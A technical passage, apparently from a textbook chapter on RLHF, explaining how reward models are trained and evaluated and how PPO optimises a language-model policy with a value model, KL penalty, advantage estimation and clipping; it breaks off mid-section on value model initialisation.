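Engineers build the reward model from a language model. At each token, the language model produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state, and its output layer converts it into one number for every token in the vocabulary. Engineers replace this layer with one that produces a single number. They usually apply the new layer at the last token of the response, because a model that reads from left to right has processed the prompt and the whole response by then.

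The new layer is small. If $\phi(x, y)$ is the hidden state, the score is a weighted sum of its entries, $r(x, y) = \eta^\top \phi(x, y)$. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 entries for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3. The gap between two responses depends on the difference between their hidden states:

$$r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) = \eta^\top \big[\phi(x, y_c) - \phi(x, y_r)\big]$$

If engineers froze the rest of the network, fitting the weights $\eta$ would be ordinary logistic regression. In practice they usually update the whole network, so training also changes which features of the text the hidden state captures. The pretrained network already represents much about language and facts, which is probably why tens of thousands of comparisons can be enough to fit the reward model.

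During training, the network scores the two responses separately, and the loss compares the two scores. Once trained, the network can score a single response in one pass.

Some reward models for mathematics predict whether an answer is correct rather than which answer people prefer. An outcome reward model estimates, at every token, the chance that the solution will end in the right answer. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. Both train on labels for single responses, so they do not need pairs.

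### Training choices

Most teams start the reward model from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues trained reward models from several starting models and found that the starting model's skills carried over to the reward model. On mathematics, reward models built from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat those built from 70-billion-parameter Llama-based models. Fine-tuning also affected performance, as Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a pretrained model but produced reward models that performed differently.

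Of two public collections of preference data, Skywork's helped most with safety and with keeping answers on topic, while the Tulu project's was better for factual accuracy. Combining them gave a higher average score than either alone for every starting model.

*PoEM* (2026) gives another indication of how much the data matters. It compared the scores that different reward models gave to responses to the same prompt. One of the smaller models trained on the same preference data as the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 accounted for 84% of the variation in the larger model's scores, while the best of nine models from other groups accounted for 43%. The Skywork models also shared a developer, so other similarities in how they were built may have contributed to the closer match.

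Teams usually train the reward model for a single epoch, or one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting. This may be too cautious. In *RewardBench 2*, eight of the 18 best combinations of starting model and data used two epochs, and reward models trained for more than one epoch did not generally produce worse policies.

Training on pairs taken from rankings can cause overfitting even in a single epoch. When an InstructGPT labeller ranked nine responses, each response appeared in eight of the resulting pairs. If the pairs were scattered through the dataset, the model would train on the same response up to eight times. Ouyang and colleagues therefore put all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch. They also divided the total loss for those pairs by the number of pairs, which kept prompts with more responses from counting for more.

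A team can also fit the whole ranking at once with the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The chance of ranking A first, B second and C third is

$$\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)} + e^{r(C)}} \times \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(B)} + e^{r(C)}}$$

The first factor is the chance of picking A from all three, and the second is the chance of picking B from the two that remain. With only two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

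When annotators record how strongly they prefer a response, a margin $m$ can pass that information to the model:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) - m\big)$$

If response A scores 1.3 and response B scores 0.2, a margin of 1 raises the loss on a label preferring A from 0.29 to 0.64, so training pushes the two scores further apart. Meta used margins for Llama 2. Lambert reports in the online edition of his RLHF Book that the company dropped them for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank as training scaled up.

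Meta also trained separate reward models on its helpfulness and safety labels. PPO needs a single reward, so Touvron and colleagues used a rule to choose between the two scores. They used the safety score if the prompt was known to be risky or if that score was below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, which meant that a dangerous answer could not make up for a low safety score by being useful. Otherwise, they used the helpfulness score.

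Many teams normalise the reward model's scores before PPO because training leaves their zero point arbitrary. The model predicts preferences from the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves its predictions unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that example answers written by the labellers had an average score of zero.

### What a single score leaves out

Normalising sets the overall average score but does not make scores comparable between prompts. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the model could add 5 to the score of every answer about the sky and subtract 5 from the score of every answer about cooking without changing its loss. An answer that scores 1.3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an answer that scores 0.2 on another. An answer with a high score is not necessarily good either, because the labels record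 only which of two responses is better.

In the Bradley-Terry model, gaps also add up across chains of comparisons. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the gap between A and C must be $2 \ln 3$, which means odds of 9 to 1, so A must beat C 90% of the time. Real choices need not follow this rule, because people might compare A and B on accuracy but A and C on tone.

The most extreme failure is a cycle. Suppose three annotators rank three responses:

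| Annotator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose that, of three annotators, two prefer response A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split in every comparison, although the annotators split two to one each time. The cycle comes from pooling their answers, since each annotator's own preferences are consistent.

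Pooling loses information even without a cycle. A can win 75% of comparisons with B because everyone is a little unsure, or because three-quarters of people always prefer A and the rest always prefer B. If each pair has only one label from an anonymous annotator, the two cases produce the same data and the same gap of 1.10. A policy trained only to maximise the score will give everyone A. This does little harm in the first case, but in the second a quarter of users always get the answer they like less.

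The pooled score can rank two responses in the opposite order from the average preference. Suppose 40% of people favour A by a gap of 4, and 60% favour B by a gap of 2. The average gap favours A by 0.4. But A wins 98% of comparisons in the first group and 12% in the second, or 46% overall, so the fitted reward model scores B higher. This happens because the sigmoid flattens at large gaps, so a strong preference counts for little more than a moderate one. Whether a model should follow the majority or the average strength of feeling is a question of values, but Bradley-Terry training with pooled labels settles it by default.

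One proposed repair is a pairwise reward model, which reads both responses together and outputs the probability that one beats the other. It can represent a cycle of preferences because it does not need to score either response. In *Skill-RM*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe how to train a policy directly on these probabilities, by maximising the chance that its response beats one from a fixed comparison policy. The drawback is that every judgement needs something to compare against, and the result depends on which comparison the team chooses.

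The natural way to account for minority preferences is to give the reward model information about the user, so that its scores can depend on it. In the three-annotator example, a separate set of scores for each person would fit every choice. This requires several labels from each identifiable person or group, but many datasets don't record who gave each label or which group they belong to. A team can also score explicit criteria separately and combine the scores with a stated rule, as Meta did with helpfulness and safety. This makes the trade-off visible, but someone still has to choose the rule.

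### Reward models that write a judgement

Language models used to label preference data can also serve as reward models during training. A generative reward model is a language model that outputs its judgement as text, often after writing out its reasoning. Engineers can prompt an ordinary language model to do this, as they do for labelling, or train one specifically for the task.

A model that writes out its judgement can work through a calculation, compare an answer with a reference or run a program before giving a verdict. Engineers can change the criteria by editing the instructions and can read the reasoning when a verdict looks wrong. But writing hundreds of tokens for each verdict takes much more computation than producing one score, and PPO needs a very large number of scores.

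*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes how one developer trained such a judge from Google's Gemma 4. The judge gives each response a helpfulness score and then ranks the two. The developer trained it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO that samples several outputs for the same prompt and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. The judge earned 4 points for a correct ranking and lost points if its scores were far from the labelled ones. It also lost half a point if its scores contradicted its ranking, and 8 points if a program could not read the verdict.

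The penalty for inaccurate scores let the judge keep learning when the ranking gave no signal. In 78% of groups, every sampled verdict picked the same side. A reward based only on the ranking would have been equal for every verdict in such a group, so none would have beaten the average and the judge would have learned nothing from that group.

Generative reward models share the position bias of AI labellers. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) presented each set of responses in two orders. A generative judge's verdict changed on 21.9% of items, compared with 0.2% for a scalar reward model of similar size, which scores each response separately. The scalar model was also generally more accurate. Teams can run a generative judge on both orders and discard contradictory verdicts, but this doubles the number of judge calls.

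Breaking a judgement into parts seems to help. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tested several ways of using the same Qwen3 model as a judge on RewardBench 2.

| What the judge's score combined | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on precise instructions |
|---|---|---|
| One overall rating | 66.3% | 34.4% |
| Ratings against a list of criteria | 72.2% | 41.7% |
| Both | 76.5% | 44.2% |
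| Both, with code to check explicit requirements | 78.1% | 53.8% |

The code helped most where a requirement was easy to check, such as a word limit. It made almost no difference elsewhere.

Generative models are often better at ranking responses than at scoring them. *RRC* (2026) reports that, when both types learn from the same preference data, generative models rank responses much more accurately but bring only marginal gains when reinforcement learning uses their output as a score. The score is usually the probability that the model gives to the token for its preferred verdict. Because the model is trained to pick the winner, this probability may be a poor measure of how much better the winner is. *RRC* proposes building the reward from rankings instead.

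### How researchers measure accuracy

The simplest way to test a reward model is to hold back some preference pairs from training and count how often the model gives the chosen response the higher score. Disagreement between annotators limits the accuracy it can reach. In the sky example, a model that prefers A matches only three of the four labels. InstructGPT's reward models matched 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in the training group and 69.6% of those made by other labellers. The first figure is close to the rate at which the training labellers agreed with each other, so there was little room to do better.

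Benchmarks avoid part of this problem by using pairs in which the better response is known. *RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used benchmark of this kind and covers chat, reasoning and safety. One kind of pair contains a correct program and one with a bug.

RM-Bench pairs correct responses with incorrect ones. The correct response looks more polished in the easy pairs, while the incorrect one does in the hard pairs. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that the smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gets 90.3% of the easy pairs right but only 54.8% of the hard ones, barely better than guessing. The 8-billion-parameter version, built from the same Qwen3 family, gets 70.1% of the hard pairs right. An older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters gets only 42.1% of them right, so its larger size did not make up for weaker training data.

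*RewardBench 2* is harder than the original RewardBench. It contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unpublished requests from real chatbot users. Most prompts come with one correct response and three incorrect ones, and the reward model has to give the correct response the highest score. Guessing scores 25% on these prompts, compared with 50% on the original benchmark. The table shows the six parts of RewardBench 2, with 2025 results for a scalar reward model and a general language model acting as a judge.

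| Part | Prompts | What the model has to recognise | Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | The response without factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | The response that obeys a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 183 | The correct solution | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | The response that complies or refuses as it should | 96.7 | 88.1 |
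| Focus | 495 | The response that stays on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | Every valid answer to a question that has several | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The last part tests how well the scores are spaced. If the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are both right. A good reward model should score them about equally and put both well above "brown". If it strongly prefers "red", reinforcement learning will train the policy to answer "red" every time.

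Malik and colleagues built the wrong answers carefully. They used AI models to check the facts and majority voting to find the mathematical solutions, followed by manual checks, but a few labels may still be wrong. The test also covers mostly objective mistakes, so a reward model could score well on it and still have poor judgement about humour or tone.

Scores for later systems are only slightly higher. Chen and colleagues compared several types in June 2026.

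| Evaluator | Type | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| RRM-32B | Trained to reason before judging | 70.1 | 85.4 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | General model with a judging prompt | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 |
| *Skill-RM* with Qwen3.5-27B | The same model with criteria and checking tools | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |

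Lambert writes in the RLHF Book that generative judges tend to score lower than scalar reward models in these tests. By mid-2026 the difference was small. The comparison includes no leading commercial model from 2026, so the best available judge may well score higher. An 8-billion-parameter scalar model that scores nearly as high as a much larger judge is still attractive for PPO because it takes little compute to run.

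Extra material helped the judge only when it was well organised. *Skill-RM* keeps criteria, reference answers and tools in a library, and the judge opens only those it needs for a given question. This raised Qwen3.5-27B's average across the three benchmarks from 83.9 to 86.2. When Chen and colleagues instead pasted material straight into the prompt, the average fell to 81.0.

High scores on these benchmarks do not carry over to every task. IF-RewardBench tests whether an evaluator ranks responses by how well they follow instructions. Scores are correlations with the correct ranking, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The Skywork model scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for Qwen3.5-27B and 0.52 for *Skill-RM*. A model that can check each requirement separately probably has an advantage when there are many requirements.

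### Whether accuracy predicts a better policy

A benchmark is useful if it predicts which reward model will train the best policy without requiring a full training run. The original RewardBench stopped predicting this as models improved. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after policy training.

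Malik and colleagues tested their benchmark, RewardBench 2, in two ways. The first was best-of-N selection, in which a fixed model generates several responses and the reward model picks one. They sampled 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B and used each of 113 reward models to pick one. A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of its choices across seven tests. Scores on the factuality questions predicted the results best.

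The link was much weaker in the second test, the PPO experiment from the previous section. The starting policy averaged 54.1 across nine tasks, and DPO on the same kind of preference data raised the average to 60.3. PPO reached about the same level with every reward model that matched the policy's starting model and prompts, even though these reward models' benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Very poor reward models gave worse results, so the benchmark could be used to rule out bad reward models but not to rank good ones.

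Best-of-N selection is an easier test for a reward model than PPO. The 16 responses come from a model that does not change, and only the order of the scores matters. PPO also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, and it keeps moving the policy towards responses that the reward model was not trained on. Malik and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the spread of a reward model's scores, as well as their accuracy, affects training. If a reward model ranks all responses correctly but gives them nearly equal scores, the policy has little to learn from.

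Two generative judges with similar accuracy can have opposite effects on the policy they are used to train. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same policy with Qwen3-14B and with RRM-32B as the judge, which had comparable results on three preference benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs. On a mixture of general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tests, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

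A more accurate reward model can produce a worse policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained some judges of creative writing to output only a verdict and others to reason first. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers then used both kinds in online DPO, which repeatedly samples two new stories from the policy and trains the policy on the judge's choice. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating.

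With a judge and a policy of 4 billion parameters each, the policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at an Elo rating of 803 and then fell to 501. The other policy peaked at 961. Elo ratings turn wins and losses into a single scale, much as Bradley-Terry does. Some reasoning judges also worked better when the team took them from a point in training before their accuracy peaked.

The ratings came from a larger reference judge instead of people. It was trained on votes on Reddit stories and matched the votes 79% of the time. It gave verdicts without reasoning, so it may have shared preferences with the other judges that did so. A smaller check with a different judge was inconclusive, and the judges with and without reasoning were also trained by different methods. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that reasoning makes a judge worse for training, but better evidence that a judge's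 accuracy on fixed pairs can fail to predict the result of training with it.

Using a larger reward model seems to help more reliably. Raychev and colleagues found that verdict-only judges larger than the policy kept improving the policy. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared scalar reward models and got the best Arena Hard results from the largest, which had 72 billion parameters. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers. The largest model also gave about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics competition, but the choice of reward model made less than a 1% difference for coding.

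A benchmark may predict training results better when its questions resemble the intended use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained the same policy on multilingual prompts with each of 17 reward models. The reward models' scores on M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench, explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while their scores on a new benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60%. The team that built the new benchmark also chose the tests for the trained policies, so the comparison may favour that benchmark.

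*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual preferences. It predicted PPO results better than two earlier personalised benchmarks, but its rank correlation was only 0.37, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for the earlier two. Reward models that take the user into account are one of the main proposals for protecting minority preferences, and researchers still lack a dependable way to tell which of them will work in training.

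Accuracy is an imperfect measure of a reward model partly because it counts every mistake equally. If the model ranks two terrible responses in the wrong order, the mistake may do no harm when the policy would almost never write either. Giving a high score to a common but misleading answer is much more serious. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) developed measures that weight mistakes by the harm they are likely to do during training. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these measures usually tracked the trained policy's performance better than accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. A team choosing between two good reward models may therefore still need to train a policy with each and compare the results.

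## Optimising the policy with PPO

A trained reward model can score as many new responses as a team can generate, and PPO uses those scores to change the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), developing it for simulated robots and Atari games. The version for language models keeps the method's main parts. The policy generates responses, a value model predicts how much reward to expect, and PPO raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than predicted. PPO also uses clipping, which limits how much each round of updates can gain from changing the policy.

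### Four models and one iteration

The usual set-up has four networks, often of similar size.

| Model | Starts as | Job during PPO | Updated by PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The fine-tuned model | Generates responses | Yes |
| Reference model | A copy of the fine-tuned model | Provides the probabilities for the KL penalty | No |
| Reward model | The model fitted to the preference pairs | Scores each finished response | No |
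| Value model | Often a copy of the reward model | Predicts, at each token, the reward still to come | Yes |

The reward model and the value model are easy to confuse because both output a single number. The reward model scores a finished response, and its score for a given text never changes during PPO. The value model predicts future reward from an unfinished response. This prediction depends on how well the current policy usually continues, so the value model has to keep learning as the policy changes.

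One iteration works like this:

```
repeat for each batch of prompts:
    sample a response to each prompt from the policy
    record each token's log-probability under the policy (old_logp)
    record each token's log-probability under the reference model (ref_logp)
    record the value model's prediction at each token (old_value)

    token_reward = -beta * (old_logp - ref_logp)
    add the reward model's score to the last token's reward
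    advantage    = GAE(token_reward, old_value)
    target       = advantage + old_value

    repeat for several passes over the batch:
        ratio = exp(new_logp - old_logp)
        update the policy to raise the clipped objective
        update the value model to lower the value loss
```

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) used batches of 512 responses and made four passes over each batch. They stopped after a million responses, or about 1,950 iterations.

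### A reward for every token

The reward model scores only the finished response, but PPO needs a reward for each token that the policy chooses. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_t$ the token at position $t$, $T$ the number of tokens in the response, and $s_t$ the prompt together with all the tokens before $y_t$. The reward for token $t$ is

$$R_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} + \begin{cases} r(x, y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

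Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the response. As before, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $r(x, y)$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. Each token's reward includes its share of the KL penalty, and the last token's reward also includes the score.

In the sky example, response A scores 1.3. Suppose the log-ratios of its tokens add up to 4, which means the policy is about 55 times as likely as the reference model to write this exact response. With $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty is $0.05 \times 4 = 0.2$, and the total reward is $1.3 - 0.2 = 1.1$.

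A token's penalty is negative, and works as a small bonus, if the policy gives the token a lower probability than the reference model does. The penalty is positive on average because the policy generates the tokens, so those it makes more likely appear more often.

### The value model and the advantage

The policy should write response A more often only if A's reward of 1.1 is higher than its responses to this prompt usually get. If they usually get 2, A was a poor attempt. The value model predicts the usual reward from the prompt alone. If it predicts 0.6, A did better than expected by $1.1 - 0.6 = 0.5$, a difference called the advantage.

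Response B scores 0.2. If its log-ratios add up to 2, its total reward is 0.1. The prompt is the same, so the value model again predicts 0.6, and B's advantage is 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. Without subtracting the prediction, PPO would raise the probability of both responses, because both have a positive reward.

PPO builds on the policy gradient, which averages the following quantity over the sampled tokens:

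$$\hat{A}_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, and $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage of token $t$. The gradient gives the direction of parameter change that makes the token more likely. The update moves the parameters in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

Subtracting a prediction might seem to change the goal of training, but on average it doesn't. Take any number $b$ that does not depend on which token the policy picks. Its average contribution to the gradient is

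$$\sum_{y_t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) \, b \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) = b \, \nabla_\theta \sum_{y_t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) = b \, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Using the value model's prediction as a baseline reduces the noise in the policy updates without changing their average direction. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) argues that this makes a value model safer than a model that rewards each intermediate step, because the policy cannot gain by exploiting mistakes in a baseline. This is strictly true only if the advantage uses the whole observed reward. When PPO replaces part of that reward with predictions, as it often does, the value model's errors can affect the result.

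The usual formula for this is generalised advantage estimation (GAE). It starts with the surprise at each token, $\delta_t$, which is the reward for that token plus the change in the prediction:

$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots + (\gamma\lambda)^{T-t}\,\delta_T$$

$V(s_t)$ is the value model's prediction, with $V(s_{T+1}) = 0$ because no reward follows the last token. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 gives later rewards less weight, but in language model training $\gamma$ is normally 1. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls the weight of later prediction errors.

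Suppose, for simplicity, that response A has three tokens with log-ratios of 1, 1 and 2, and that the value model predicts 0.6 before the first token, 0.7 before the second and 0.9 before the third.

| Token | Reward | Prediction | Surprise | Advantage, λ = 1 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| 2 | −0.05 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
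| 3 | 1.20 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel out, and each advantage is the reward received from that point on minus the prediction at that point. The first token has an advantage of 0.5, as before. These estimates have no bias from the value model, but they are noisy because the final reward also depends on the tokens that follow. With $\lambda = 0$ each token gets credit only for the immediate change in the prediction. This is less noisy, but errors in the value model bias the estimates.

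### Refitting the value model

After computing the advantages, PPO trains the value model to predict more accurately. The target for each token is $\hat{G}_t = \hat{A}_t + V_{\text{old}}(s_t)$, where $V_{\text{old}}$ is the value model's prediction before the update. With $\lambda = 1$, the target is the reward that followed, which is 1.1 for the first token of response A.

The basic loss is the squared difference between prediction and target. Many implementations also limit how far a prediction can move in one round:

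$$L_V = \frac{1}{2}\,\text{mean}_t \, \max\left\{ \big(V(s_t) - \hat{G}_t\big)^2, \; \big(\bar{V}_t - \hat{G}_t\big)^2 \right\}$$

$\bar{V}_t$ is the new prediction $V(s_t)$, restricted to the range from $V_{\text{old}}(s_t) - \epsilon_v$ to $V_{\text{old}}(s_t) + \epsilon_v$. Suppose the old prediction is 0.6, the target is 1.1 and $\epsilon_v$ is 0.2. If the updates raise the prediction to 0.9, the restricted prediction is 0.8. The loss uses 0.8 because it is further from the target than 0.9. Raising the prediction further would not lower this loss, so that token has no further effect on the value model until the next batch.

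### Clipping the policy update

Generating responses takes a lot of time, so PPO uses each batch for several updates. After the first update, the policy in training is no longer the policy that wrote the responses. PPO corrects for this with the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

If the goal were just to maximise $\rho_t \hat{A}_t$, repeated updates on the same few responses could change the policy drastically. Schulman and colleagues proposed the clipped objective to remove the incentive:

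$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \text{mean}_t \, \min\left\{ \rho_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t, \; \text{clip}\big(\rho_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon\big)\,\hat{A}_t \right\}$$

The clip function replaces any ratio below $1 - \epsilon$ with $1 - \epsilon$ and any ratio above $1 + \epsilon$ with $1 + \epsilon$. A common choice for $\epsilon$ is 0.2, which gives a range from 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose a token in response A has an advantage of 0.5, and an update raises its probability from 0.20 to 0.26, a ratio of 1.3. Without clipping, the objective for this token would be $1.3 \times 0.5 = 0.65$. Clipping the ratio at 1.2 reduces it to $1.2 \times 0.5 = 0.60$. Raising the probability further leaves the objective at 0.60, so the token stops contributing to the gradient.

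For a token in response B with an advantage of −0.5, the update should lower the token's probability. The table gives the objective for both tokens when the probability rises from 0.20 to 0.26 or falls to 0.14.

| Advantage | New probability | Ratio | Unclipped | Clipped | Objective | Remaining push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 1.3 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 | None |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 | Up |
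| −0.5 | 0.14 | 0.7 | −0.35 | −0.40 | −0.40 | None |
| −0.5 | 0.26 | 1.3 | −0.65 | −0.60 | −0.65 | Down |

Taking the minimum makes the rule one-sided. If a token's probability has moved far enough in the direction that improves the objective, its gradient becomes zero. If the probability has moved the wrong way, perhaps because of updates for other tokens, the full gradient remains and can bring it back. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an equivalent test, in which a token contributes to the update if $\hat{A}_t(\rho_t - 1) \le 0$ or $|\rho_t - 1| \le \epsilon$.

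The ratio can still move well outside the clipping range, because all tokens share the same parameters and an update for one token can shift the ratio for another. Clipping also compares the policy only with the version that generated the current batch, and that version changes with every batch. Nearly two thousand small steps can therefore add up to a very different model, which is why the pipeline also uses a KL penalty on distance from the fixed reference model.

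In the original PPO experiments, Schulman and colleagues compared several objectives on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82, while the best of several penalties on the KL divergence between the old and new policies averaged 0.74. With no limit on the update, the average was −0.39, because the policy trained on one task ended up much worse than random.

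For language models, though, the ratio can be a poor measure of how much the policy has changed. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) gives two examples. If a token's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, the ratio is 100 and clipping applies, although less than 0.1% of the total probability has moved. If another token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, which is within the usual clipping range, although 19% of the total probability has moved to other tokens. PPO therefore constrains rare tokens, which are often exploratory, but allows large changes to common ones.

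*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes limiting the change in the probabilities themselves, a variant known as DPPO. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, tested DPPO on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve, so any sound training method should reach nearly full marks. The reward rose and then collapsed with ordinary PPO but stayed stable with DPPO. The test used one small model on a deliberately easy task, and Penghui Qi also led the work that introduced DPPO. The arithmetic behind the objection is sound, but it's less clear how often the problem ruins a training run.

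### What it costs in memory

PPO needs far more memory than supervised fine-tuning because it trains two models and keeps two more available. A common estimate for training with the Adam optimiser is 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient and 12 for a high-precision copy and two running averages. A frozen model needs only the 2 bytes for each parameter. For four models with 7 billion parameters each, this gives:

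| Model | Bytes per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 16 | 112 GB |
| Value model | 16 | 112 GB |
| Reference model | 2 | 14 GB |
| Reward model | 2 | 14 GB |
| Total | | 252 GB |

Supervised fine-tuning of the same policy would take 112 GB. Neither figure includes the memory for generating responses or for activations, the intermediate results that the software stores while computing gradients. The old policy adds almost no memory, because PPO stores only its log-probabilities for the sampled tokens.

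An Nvidia H100 has 80 GB of memory, so even the 252 GB would require four of them. Huang and colleagues used eight. For their largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, they divided the optimiser's data among the GPUs and moved the reference and reward models to the computer's main memory. By the estimate above, moving those two frozen models frees only 28 GB. The policy and the value model use most of the memory, which partly explains the appeal of algorithms without a value model.

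### Implementation details that matter

PPO has a reputation for being hard to reproduce, because small choices in the code can change the result without causing an error. Huang and colleagues tried to reproduce OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts and listed more than 20 such choices. They trained Pythia models of three sizes, with four random seeds for each. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, summaries from their best 6.9-billion-parameter model beat human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. PPO's summaries were longer than those from supervised fine-tuning, but they still won more often when the team compared summaries of similar length.

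Several of the choices concern how a response ends. A language model marks the end with a special token, and software often uses the same token to pad short examples to a common length. Training ignores padding, so if the two tokens are the same, it also ignores the end marker, and the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues therefore used a separate padding token.

The reward model's output is meaningful only at the end marker, because training applied the loss only there. In one example, the output was −4.87 at the first token of a summary and 0.65 at the end. A response cut off at the length limit has no end marker, so it has no valid score. The team gave these responses a fixed reward of −1, which also encouraged the policy to finish within the limit. This reward works as a penalty only if finished responses usually score higher than −1. The team had shifted the scores so that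 human-written summaries averaged zero, which makes this more likely but does not guarantee it.

Another choice is to switch off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same model gives the same token a slightly different probability each time. The ratio $\rho_t$ then differs from 1 before any update, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable.

Newer systems have a similar problem because they often generate responses with fast software and train with different software, and the two can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) corrects for the difference and leaves out any response in which a token's two probabilities are too far apart.

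Huang and colleagues also tested reward whitening, which divides the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. It led to shorter summaries that GPT-3.5 preferred less often, but the difference mostly disappeared when they compared summaries of similar length. They explain the reasoning for most of their other choices but do not compare runs with and without them. Their results show that the whole recipe works for short summaries, but not how much each part contributes.

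### Where the value model goes wrong

Later research attributes much of PPO's instability to the value model. Most of this work studies long mathematical reasoning with verifiable rewards, which come from a rule or test such as checking the final answer, and the experiments often omit the KL penalty. The findings about advantages and value predictions should partly carry over to preference training because the formulas are the same, but the gains may differ in size.

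#### A bad starting point

Huang and colleagues initialised the value model as a copy of the reward model, following OpenAI. Yuan, Yue and colleagues found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) that this can ruin training on long answers. The reward model gives unfinished text low scores, as in the summary above, where the score began at −4.87 and ended at 0.65. A value model copied from it would predict −4.87 near the start, so the final score of 0.65 would look like a gain of about 5.5 even if the response was ordinary.

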